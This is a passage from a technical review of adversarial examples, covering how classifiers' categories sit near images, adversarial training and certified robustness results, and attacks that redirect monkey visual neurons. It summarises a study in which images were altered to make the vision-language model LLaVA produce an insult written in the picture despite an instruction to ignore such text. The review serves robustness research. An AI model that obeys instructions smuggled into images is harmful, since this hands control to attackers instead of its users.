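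For every digit, the algorithm started from random pixels and took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. On AlexNet, static reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent across the 1,000 ImageNet categories after 20,000 rounds, although it reached 99 per cent for 45 of them. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

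Nguyen and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra category for the evolved patterns. New patterns still fooled the digit classifier after fifteen rounds of retraining, but AlexNet's median confidence in new patterns fell to 11.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier may assign a category far more of image space than the category's training images occupy. But their patterns, like the images that Galloway and colleagues made from noise, are too far from photographs to show how close the categories' regions come to photographs.

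### Measuring the dimension of a category

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a category as all the images it assigns to that category with confidence above 0.9. To sample an image from it, they start with random pixel values and follow the gradient, as in a targeted attack, until the network's confidence in the category passes 0.9. They collected up to a million images per category this way and estimated the dimension of each collection with two measures.

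The participation ratio measures how evenly the images vary across different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the collection's principal directions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

A variance-based estimate of dimension gives exactly 10 when the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate instead uses the distances from each image to the two closest images in the collection. In d dimensions, the probability that the second-nearest is more than twice as far away as the nearest is 2^(−d), which is a half on a line but about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed distance ratios. It is too low when d is large, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

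The table compares the sampled images with real photographs of one category. For ImageNet, the confidence threshold was 0.8.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, sampled images | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, sampled images | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
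| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed categories, so the researchers required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a caption. Random letters used as the caption gave much the same dimension as a real description. But photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. The 0.6 threshold therefore excludes typical photographs of cats, and the CLIP figures describe only images with unusually high scores.

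### Why more dimensions could mean shorter distances

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link between dimension and distance with a simple model. A category is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii.

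The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The mean squared difference between two random pixel values is 1/6, and the full difference counts towards the distance to the ellipsoid in each of these directions. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

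With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 expected between two random images. Each extra dimension lowers the first term by 1/6. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with the paper's radii, which range from 6 to 30, the formula gives about 11, although the figure in the paper's text is about 50.

The drop is large, but the remaining distance is still much greater than the distance to adversarial examples. A squared distance of 11 is a distance of 3.3, about 15 times the median distance of 0.22 that a targeted attack needed on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model shows that distance can fall as dimension rises, but it doesn't predict how near the errors are.

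### Tests on 18 networks

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional categories, and those categories should be farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from one with no robust accuracy at 8/255 to some of the most robust available. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their categories.

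Both predictions held. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250. The average squared distance between the starting image and the sampled image was close to zero for the highest-dimensional categories and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Samples from nearly all the categories looked like noise. A network with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. A network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy had much lower ratios for horses (140), dogs (133) and deer (80), and produced a few recognisable images of each. These ratios are still well above the figure for photographs, which is about 10. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will persist as long as this gap remains.

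### How much comes from the starting noise

For an ordinary network, the samples start as full-dimensional noise and hardly move before the network's confidence passes 0.9. Their participation ratio should therefore be close to that of the noise, which we can calculate.

The true variance of random pixels is the same in every direction, but a finite sample makes it look uneven. According to *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), if the true variances are all 1, the measured variances have a mean of 1 and a variance of about q, where q is the number of dimensions, D, divided by the number of samples. The participation ratio is then D/(1 + q). For a million images of pure noise, it would be about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, close to the values reported for ordinary networks.

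The measurement still gives some information about the network. If a category were a flat sheet with d dimensions through the centre of the cube, the average squared distance to it from a random image would be (3,072 − d)/12. For that average to be below 1, the sheet would need more than 3,060 dimensions. A short distance from a random image therefore rules out a low-dimensional flat sheet. But the high participation ratio then follows almost automatically from the short distance, so the two predictions are much less independent than they look.

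*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, started from a training photograph of one category instead of from noise. It searched for an image that the network would assign to another category with 50 per cent confidence, changing the photograph only along a limited number of random directions. The fewer directions the search needs, the higher the dimension of the target category, just as a random line in three dimensions usually misses another line but hits a plane. For a ResNet with over 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, every category had an estimated dimension above 3,000, which means that fewer than 72 random directions were enough.

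High dimension therefore doesn't require noisy starting points, and the broad regions described earlier would also produce it. If a category filled everything beyond a flat boundary, a single random direction would nearly always lead into it, and its estimated dimension would be almost 3,072. The search measures how many directions are needed but not how far the image has to move, so it doesn't show that the category is close to the image.

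### High dimension without much volume

Salvatore and colleagues describe a 3,060-dimensional category as filling nearly all of image space. Not every category can do this by volume. Only one category can have a confidence above 0.9 on any image, so the regions where each category exceeds 0.9 don't overlap. On average, each of ten categories can fill at most a tenth of image space, and each of 1,000 categories at most a thousandth.

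A set can also have a high participation ratio and no volume. For example, the images whose pixel values are all rational numbers have no volume, but they are spread evenly in every direction, so their participation ratio is 3,072. A high ratio is therefore consistent with both the scattered errors that Szegedy and colleagues imagined in 2013 and large solid regions.

A category also does not need much volume to be close to random images. By concentration of measure, a category with one trillionth of the cube's volume would lie within a distance of 2.8 of at least half of all random images. Two random images are typically about 22.6 apart. This helps explain why noise is close to every category, but photographs are not spread through the cube the way noise is.

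In the strict mathematical sense, each of these regions has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network. Confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 0.9 for an image, it is also above 0.9 throughout a small ball around that image. The figure of 250 for robust networks describes how the sampled images are spread out, and the sampling finds only the parts of the region that gradient ascent reaches from noise.

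The same reasoning applies to people, who would still recognise a cat under a faint layer of noise, even though that noise adds variation in every direction. The comparison with photographs is therefore uneven, because it counts every image the network accepts but, for people, only photographs that somebody took. The nearest-neighbour estimate is especially sensitive to noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that noise made it far too high on artificial data.

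Faint noise would hardly change the participation ratio, but strong noise around the subject would. Suppose a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels sits in a 224-by-224 frame of static. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the framed pictures have a ratio of about 500, and people would easily recognise them. A ratio of 500 is still far below 130,000, so the gap between people and ordinary networks would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but it would be smaller than the table suggests.

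Even the figure for photographs is disputed. A participation ratio of 10 is more plausible than the 260 that Fort and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 category. Their figure would mean that the most robust networks already match photographs, but it conflicts with their finding that about 98 directions capture 90 per cent of a category's variance. In that case the ratio can't exceed 98/0.9², or 121.

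### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

The 18 networks differ in many ways besides dimension, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing dimension would make a network robust. A smaller gradient could produce both low dimension and robustness. If a network's scores change more slowly as the image changes, its errors tend to be farther from photographs, and gradient ascent from noise has to move the image farther to reach high confidence. Moving it farther can leave less of the original noise in the sample and lower the measured dimension.

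The fixed confidence threshold is another problem. Halving all of a network's scores before they become probabilities would leave every answer, and therefore the true robust accuracy, unchanged. But with two categories, a confidence of 0.9 would then require a lead of 4.4 in the original scores instead of 2.2, so the high-confidence region would shrink and its edge would move away from the noise. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for a robust network. The test would be fairer if the threshold were set relative to each network's usual confidence.

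Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend among networks without adversarial training. Those with higher-dimensional categories were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension. Training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it, although such a network learns nothing that helps it classify new images. Averaging the predictions of several networks also lowered the dimension, but improved accuracy. These results show that a lower dimension doesn't always mean a better classifier. They don't directly contradict the 2026 study, because random corruption is not an attack and the two studies measured dimension differently.

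Changing a network's geometry and then measuring its robustness would be better evidence of cause. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports a similar experiment, in which aligning a network's gradients with a few of the main directions of variation in the data made it more robust to gradient-based attacks. This supports the idea that sensitivity in the remaining directions is harmful, but the experiment changed the gradients, not the dimension of whole categories. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes the same sensitivity to training's slow progress in directions where the data vary little. If that is right, the categories' high dimension could be a symptom of incomplete training.

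### From noise to photographs

Adversarial examples start from photographs, but the main tests measured distances from noise. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs in an appendix, but showed the comparison for only one category, trucks. In networks where the truck category was far from noise, it was also far from photographs, though the distances from photographs were slightly shorter.

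The comparison supports using noise to rank networks, but the distances are much longer than those in typical attacks. A squared distance of 600 is an L2 distance of about 24, while a change within the usual limit of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. The network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy still got about 29 per cent of test photographs wrong, either unaltered or after a change within that limit.

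The difference arises partly because an attack succeeds as soon as any wrong category has the highest score, while the sampling continues until one chosen category reaches 90 per cent confidence. The sampling also doesn't look for the shortest route, so its distances are only upper bounds on the shortest distance.

For ordinary networks, the targeted attacks described earlier are more direct evidence that every category lies near each photograph.

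## How far robust training and guarantees keep errors away from an image

Most of the distances reported so far come from networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Training on adversarial examples moves the nearest error much farther from an image, and some classifiers come with a proof that no change within a certain distance of an image can alter their answer.

### Training on attacked images

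For each batch of training photographs, adversarial training attacks the current network by searching for changes within the budget that raise the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their original labels. Because this adjustment changes the network, the next batch needs a new attack.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

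Σ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where L is the loss, the sum runs over training images x with labels y, and each maximum is over all changes δ no larger than ε. No practical method finds these maxima exactly, so a short gradient attack stands in for them. For CIFAR-10, a common choice is ten steps that each move a pixel value by at most 2/255, with a total limit of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of such a training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

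Networks trained this way overfit easily. Their loss on attacked training images keeps falling while their robustness on test images gets worse. The most effective remedy so far is adding synthetic training images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 55.27 per cent without synthetic images, 63.35 with one million, 67.31 with 20 million and 70.69 with 50 million. The networks and training times also differed, so the extra images don't account for the whole rise.

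Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier so that its internal activity on an attacked image resembled the diffusion model's activity on the original. This added 2.4 points when they trained without synthetic images, but only 0.7 points when they used 50 million.

### How many images still have an error nearby

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness when they classify an image, because attacks tailored to them often succeed. The defence that Zhang and colleagues largely broke relied on such randomness, which had helped to mask the gradients.

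*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's most robust networks, all of which use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The table also includes two networks from Huang and colleagues and a version of CLIP from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the percentage of correctly classified images for which an attack found an error within the budget.

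| Network | Images | Budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Error found nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 19.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/2 | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 95.13 | 72.03 | 24.3 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 8.6 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 40.4 |
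| MeanSparse, Swin-L | ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 21.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, CLIP | ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 19.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 76.30 | 56.42 | 26.1 |

On an ordinary network, every CIFAR-10 image that Paiton and colleagues tested had an error within an L2 distance of 0.5. On the best robust network, attacks find an error within that distance for about one in twelve correctly classified images. A stronger attack could raise that share, but unless current attacks miss most of the errors, the density at this radius comes from ordinary training rather than from photographs or neural networks in general.

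The share depends heavily on the budget. For the CIFAR-10 transformer from Huang and colleagues, it rises from 3.6 per cent at 2/255 to 24.3 per cent at 8/255. It also depends on the kind of image. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from the start on attacked versions of about a billion web pictures. Under attack at 4/255, it lost about 11 per cent of its correct answers on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but 53 per cent on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers. Ordinary CLIP lost every correct answer on both.

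MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network without changing its weights. For each channel, it measures the mean and spread of the values across the training set, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself. This stops small deviations, which an attack could build up, from reaching the next layer. On CIFAR-10, it raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. The replacement also makes the gradient zero near the mean, which could hide errors from gradient attacks. AutoAttack's gradient-free search reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, so the 1.57-point gain is less certain than the original score.

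Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. At the L-infinity budgets in the table, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The most robust ImageNet network was 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. A common explanation is that adversarial training discards features that are useful but fragile. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tried to keep some of these features by leaving the most important parts of each training image unaltered. They report higher accuracy on unaltered images with robustness largely intact.

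### What more data and computing power could achieve

To find out how far scale alone could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the results to a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones, the fitted E corresponded to a robust accuracy of only about 90 per cent.

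The formula worked well at testable scales. According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget scored 71.59 per cent, compared with 70.69 per cent for the larger network. The largest run reached 73.71 per cent, then a record.

The ceiling is much less certain. Getting close to it would take an estimated 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The largest runs behind the forecast used a little over 10^21 operations, so it extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation. It also assumes the same family of networks and the same training method, and a better method could change both the computation needed and the ceiling.

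Progress since then has been slow. MeanSparse added its 1.57 points two months later, and in July 2026 Bunzel noted that the newest network on the leaderboard still dated from 2024. The 2026 transformer from Huang and colleagues reached 72.03 per cent with 50 million synthetic images. The record is about 15 points below the predicted ceiling, so these results give little evidence about whether that ceiling is right.

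Some of the same researchers have since tried using more computation when the model answers. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA, which answers questions about images using CLIP's image encoder. They told it to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to make the model produce an insult written in it. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1 on the most robust version, making the insult much less likely. On ordinary LLaVA, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Extra computation at this stage seems to add to robustness from training but can't replace it.

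### Guarantees from a vote over noisy copies

A certified radius rules out any change of answer within that distance of an image, which a failed attack cannot do. Randomized smoothing is the most widely used way to get a certified radius for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the image can move before that answer could change. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning answer. If the image moves a distance r, the share falls by the most when the winning region is a half-space and the move heads straight for its edge. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at

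r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58 in L2. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. Here it guarantees a minimum distance to a boundary of any shape, because a flat one is the worst case. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the network that labels the individual copies can still have errors right next to the photograph.

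The program can only estimate p from samples, which limits the radius it can certify. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.95, so this many copies can't certify a distance of 1 even when they all agree. Stronger noise would extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet test photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2023 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Those photographs have no error within 0.5, apart from a small chance that the sampling used to certify them gave a wrong result. That radius is more than five times the median distance of 0.09 to the nearest error found for an ordinary ResNet-50.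 The other 29 per cent may or may not have an error within 0.5, because failing to certify an image doesn't prove that an error exists.

An L2 radius of 0.5 is still small compared with the changes used in L-infinity tests. At ImageNet size, changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius. A radius of 0.5 covers a change to every value only if each one moves by less than about a third of a brightness step. The 71 per cent certified and the 62.12 per cent measured by AutoAttack therefore apply to very different sets of changes.

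### Guarantees from limited sensitivity

The margin argument gives another kind of certificate by dividing the winning score's lead by the network's Lipschitz constant, but the bound on AlexNet's constant was too large to make this useful. Designers can instead restrict every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The layers' Lipschitz constants then multiply to at most 1, however many layers there are.

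If a network's list of scores never moves farther in L2 distance than the image does, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of L2 distance. So if the top score leads the next by 0.71, no change to the image within an L2 distance of 0.5 can alter the predicted class. This certificate takes one pass through the network instead of 100,000, and it holds with certainty.

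Even with this restriction, a network could in principle have a useful radius around each photograph. The gap between the closest CIFAR-10 categories is 3.61, which leaves room for a radius of 1.8. Such a network is hard to train because a layer that can't stretch distances can't amplify faint but important differences between two animals, just as it can't amplify an attack. Huang and colleagues note that certified methods often either make classification much slower or do worse than adversarially trained networks when attacked.

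### When the right answer changes within the budget

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both count the original label as correct for every image within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues challenged this in 2020, because a change within the budget can still turn the pictured object into something else, and a classifier that keeps its answer is then wrong. They called this an invariance error, to distinguish it from a sensitivity error, where the classifier changes its answer although the object is the same. Their small changes to handwritten digits altered which digit people saw, but robust classifiers, including certified ones, kept their original answers.

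The distance between real images sets one limit on how large a fixed budget can be. The two closest MNIST digits from different categories are 3.03 apart, so a classifier whose answer stayed the same within 1.6 of every digit would have to give both the same label and get one wrong. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are too small for this limit to apply, but some altered images within those budgets may still show a different object.

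Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The researchers judged 727 of them, or 7.3 per cent of the whole test set, invalid, meaning that the original category was no longer recognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same wrong choice as the network.

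Assuming that people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46 per cent. This is close to the ceiling their formula predicted, and they argue that both figures reflect the same invalid images. The agreement could also be a coincidence, since the human figure depends on only three people and on attacks designed for one network.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for humans to 96.46 per cent. The corrected figure may overstate the network's accuracy, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images on which it kept the original label. If an attack changed the object in some of them, the network made an invariance error that the benchmark counted as a success.

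A single perturbation budget for all images is a crude standard, because at 8/255 some pictures still plainly show the original object while others have become something else. When the object has changed, a good classifier should change its answer, so that change shouldn't count towards the density of errors.

### What the nearest errors of robust networks look like

Attacks on ordinary networks usually add what looks like faint noise, while attacks on robust networks more often have to change the picture in a way that makes sense to a person. McDonald and colleagues altered a photograph of a football until the model LLaVA described the ball's shape as a cube. For the ordinary version of LLaVA, a noise-like pattern was enough, and the ball still looked round. For the most robust version, the attack succeeded only by making the ball look like a box. When the researchers also instructed the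 model to rely on a written description of the ball as round, the attack took many more steps and produced a more convincing box.

Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect with words. When they attacked their most robust version of LLaVA, readable text sometimes appeared in the altered picture, although the attack could change pixels in any pattern within the budget. The gradient search had arrived at a known way to fool models like CLIP, which is to write a misleading word on an object.

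These results suggest that robust networks rely more on features that people also use, but they don't show that networks and people draw category boundaries in the same places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether they do with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

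The 50 per cent figure comes partly from the design, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers and their average has to be 50 per cent. It shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it exaggerates how far robust classifiers in general are from human judgement. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

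## Reversing the category preference of network units and visual neurons

The distances discussed so far concern a classifier's final answer. Small changes to an image can also redirect the internal activity that produces the answer. Experiments have shown this in artificial networks and, more recently, in the visual cortex of monkeys.

### Copying another picture's internal activity

A targeted attack only has to give one category the highest score, and many patterns of internal activity can do that. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) set a harder goal. They took two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source until a chosen layer of the network responded to it almost as it did to the guide. In one example, the altered photograph of a car produced nearly the same activity as a photograph of a dog.

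If φ(x) is the list of values that a layer computes for image x, the search minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖²

while keeping every pixel value of x within 10/255 of the source. In CaffeNet, the layer just before the category scores has 4,096 values. The search closed 88 per cent of the distance between the source's activity and the guide's in this layer, on average. The guide was not visible in the altered images.

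The category labels changed too, although the search didn't use them. Across 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases. In a further test of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in this layer 71 per cent of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples also got the wrong label, but their internal activity resembled that of real photographs much less closely.

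This effect also occurs in untrained networks. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights, the search still closed 74 per cent of the distance, or 88 per cent if the random weights were orthonormal (a condition that limits how much each layer distorts distances). This fits the theorems on random networks, but near-linearity alone does not explain it. When the researchers replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the resulting images closed only about 20 per cent of the distance.

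The method often failed on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images unless the limit was loose enough for traces of the guide to be visible. This is consistent with digits lying farther from the nearest category boundary.

### Neurons that prefer a category

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. Researchers measure the response of its neurons in spikes, or brief electrical pulses, per second. Many IT neurons respond more to images of some categories, such as faces or hands, than to others, a property called category selectivity. Neuroscientists no longer regard single IT neurons as pure detectors of one category, but many still consider the order of a neuron's category preferences important.

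That order can be hard to interpret even for unaltered photographs. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They used the firing of neurons in monkeys to guide two image generators, one that makes textures and one that makes realistic objects. In the posterior part of IT, the texture generator produced images that raised the firing rate in 67 of 106 experiments, and the object generator did so in 65. The two resulting images usually looked different overall but shared local patterns, such as a curved edge. A neuron that depends on patterns like these could respond strongly to a picture that contains nothing from its preferred category.

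### Attacking a neuron through a model of it

A white-box attack on a neuron would need gradients that nobody can compute, and random changes to the image are a poor substitute. Guo, Lee and colleagues therefore attacked a model of the neurons and showed the resulting images to a monkey (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, 2022).

They recorded from 21 neural sites in IT. Each site is one electrode, which usually picks up several nearby neurons. They defined the sensitivity of a site as

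s(ε) = average over images x of max |r(x + δ) − r(x)| / σ,

where r is the site's response, the maximum is over changes δ with an L2 length of at most ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. If σ is 30 spikes per second and the strongest change raises the response from 60 to 90, the sensitivity for that image is 1. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with network units, whose values have no physical unit.

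The experiment repeated a loop over six days:

1. The researchers started with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, and added a layer that turned its internal activity into 21 predicted responses. On the first day, this added layer had random weights.
2. For each site, they used gradients to find the image changes that the model predicted would raise or lower the response most, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
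3. They showed the original and altered photographs to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, in shuffled order, and counted the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
4. Overnight, they refitted the whole model to the recorded responses. The next day they used it to alter a new set of photographs.

The attacks improved as the model learned, and at an L2 budget of 1 the measured effect rose 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Gaussian noise of the same length had much less effect, and so did moving the photograph slightly towards an image from another category. An altered photograph appeared on average 25 minutes before or after its original, so recent exposure to the same picture is unlikely to explain the difference in the monkey's neural responses.

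Noise in the recordings could have inflated the measured sensitivity. A neuron never responds exactly the same way twice, so the absolute difference between two responses is usually above zero even if the image hasn't changed. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then cancels out on average, and the method underestimates the sensitivity whenever the model gets the direction wrong.

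### How the neurons compare with network units

In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks changed the responses of units in the last layer before the category scores by an average of more than ten times the units' usual variation across photographs. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than these units.

Surprisingly, units in two networks trained on adversarial examples with an L2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and the attacks on the monkey's neurons used an imperfect model. A better model could only raise the neurons' estimated sensitivity, so Guo and colleagues concluded that the units of robust networks are already at least as robust as IT sites.

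That conclusion is a little too strong. The network figures are also lower bounds, although much tighter ones, because each is the best of 100 gradient searches, which may have missed the true maximum. The choice of layer may matter too, since the layer that best matched IT was somewhat earlier in the network than the one used for the comparison. Recording several neurons with one electrode could also hide some of their sensitivity. If neighbouring neurons respond alike to whole photographs but differently to fine detail, the effects of a small change will partly cancel in the pooled signal.

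The comparison also covers only individual units and sites. It doesn't show that a robust network recognises objects as reliably as a monkey does.

### From least preferred to most preferred

Guo and colleagues then tested whether small changes to photographs could reverse a site's category preference. They used responses to many unaltered photographs to find each site's most and least preferred ImageNet categories. They altered photographs from the least preferred category, which was dogs for one site, to raise the site's response as much as possible.

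Across 17 sites, the altered photographs produced a response equal to the average for the preferred category at a mean L2 distance of 4.0 ± 1.6, according to a graph's caption. The caption gives 2.5 for the example site alone, whereas the main text gives slightly over 2.5 as the average. The caption is probably right about the average, since it separates the example from the mean and reports the spread between sites.

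A distance of 4.0 is small for a photograph of this size. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values, each changes by 2.6 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. But it is about 44 times the median distance from a photograph to the nearest category boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50.

At a distance of 10, or 6.6 brightness steps per value, the altered photographs drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images of the preferred categories. The altered images usually didn't look like members of the preferred category, so the attack hadn't simply added a faint copy of the preferred object to a photograph of a dog.

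The reported test covered only one direction, increasing the site's response to photographs from its least preferred category. It shows that such a photograph lies near an image that the site responds to as strongly as to its preferred images. It did not measure how small a change would eliminate the response to a preferred photograph.

### Whether such images are dense

Guo and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples for neurons are "dense in the image space", meaning that such images exist close to any starting photograph. They compared these examples to those that Szegedy and colleagues found for networks.

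At all 21 sites, the average effect rose significantly as the L2 budget grew from 1 to 10, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual neurons. The evidence across images is weaker, because each site's average on the final day covered 42 photographs per budget and could rise even if some of them had no effect. To measure individual photographs reliably, the researchers recorded ten more repeats of 100 photographs at three sites. The effect rose significantly for most of these photographs, but not all.

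A rise in response is also a weaker result than a category reversal. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, but a firing rate changes gradually, so a claim about density needs a threshold for success. One natural threshold is the average response to the preferred category. The study reports how large an image change the average site needed to reach that threshold, but not what share of photographs reached it at each distance.

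The result therefore supports the more limited claim that small changes to typical photographs have large effects on the response at every recorded site. The attacks relied on an imperfect model, so the share of photographs for which some small change has a strong effect is probably higher than the recordings show. It is plausible but unproven that adversarial examples are dense for these neurons, as they are for ordinary classifiers.

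Even if nearly every photograph could redirect a single site, the animal might still recognise the object. Suppose a decision depends equally on 100 sites that vary independently. Shifting one site by three standard deviations moves the average of all 100 by only 0.3 of that average's standard deviation. Guo and colleagues suggested that the brain might correct errors by combining many neurons in this way, or that object recognition in primates is less robust than it seems. Researchers need to attack many neurons at once and measure what the animal sees to tell these explanations apart.

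### Pushing a group of neurons in a chosen direction

Attacking many neurons is harder than attacking one because a change designed for one site may also disturb its neighbours. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control the whole pattern of activity across a small group of IT sites in three monkeys, typically about ten sites at a time.

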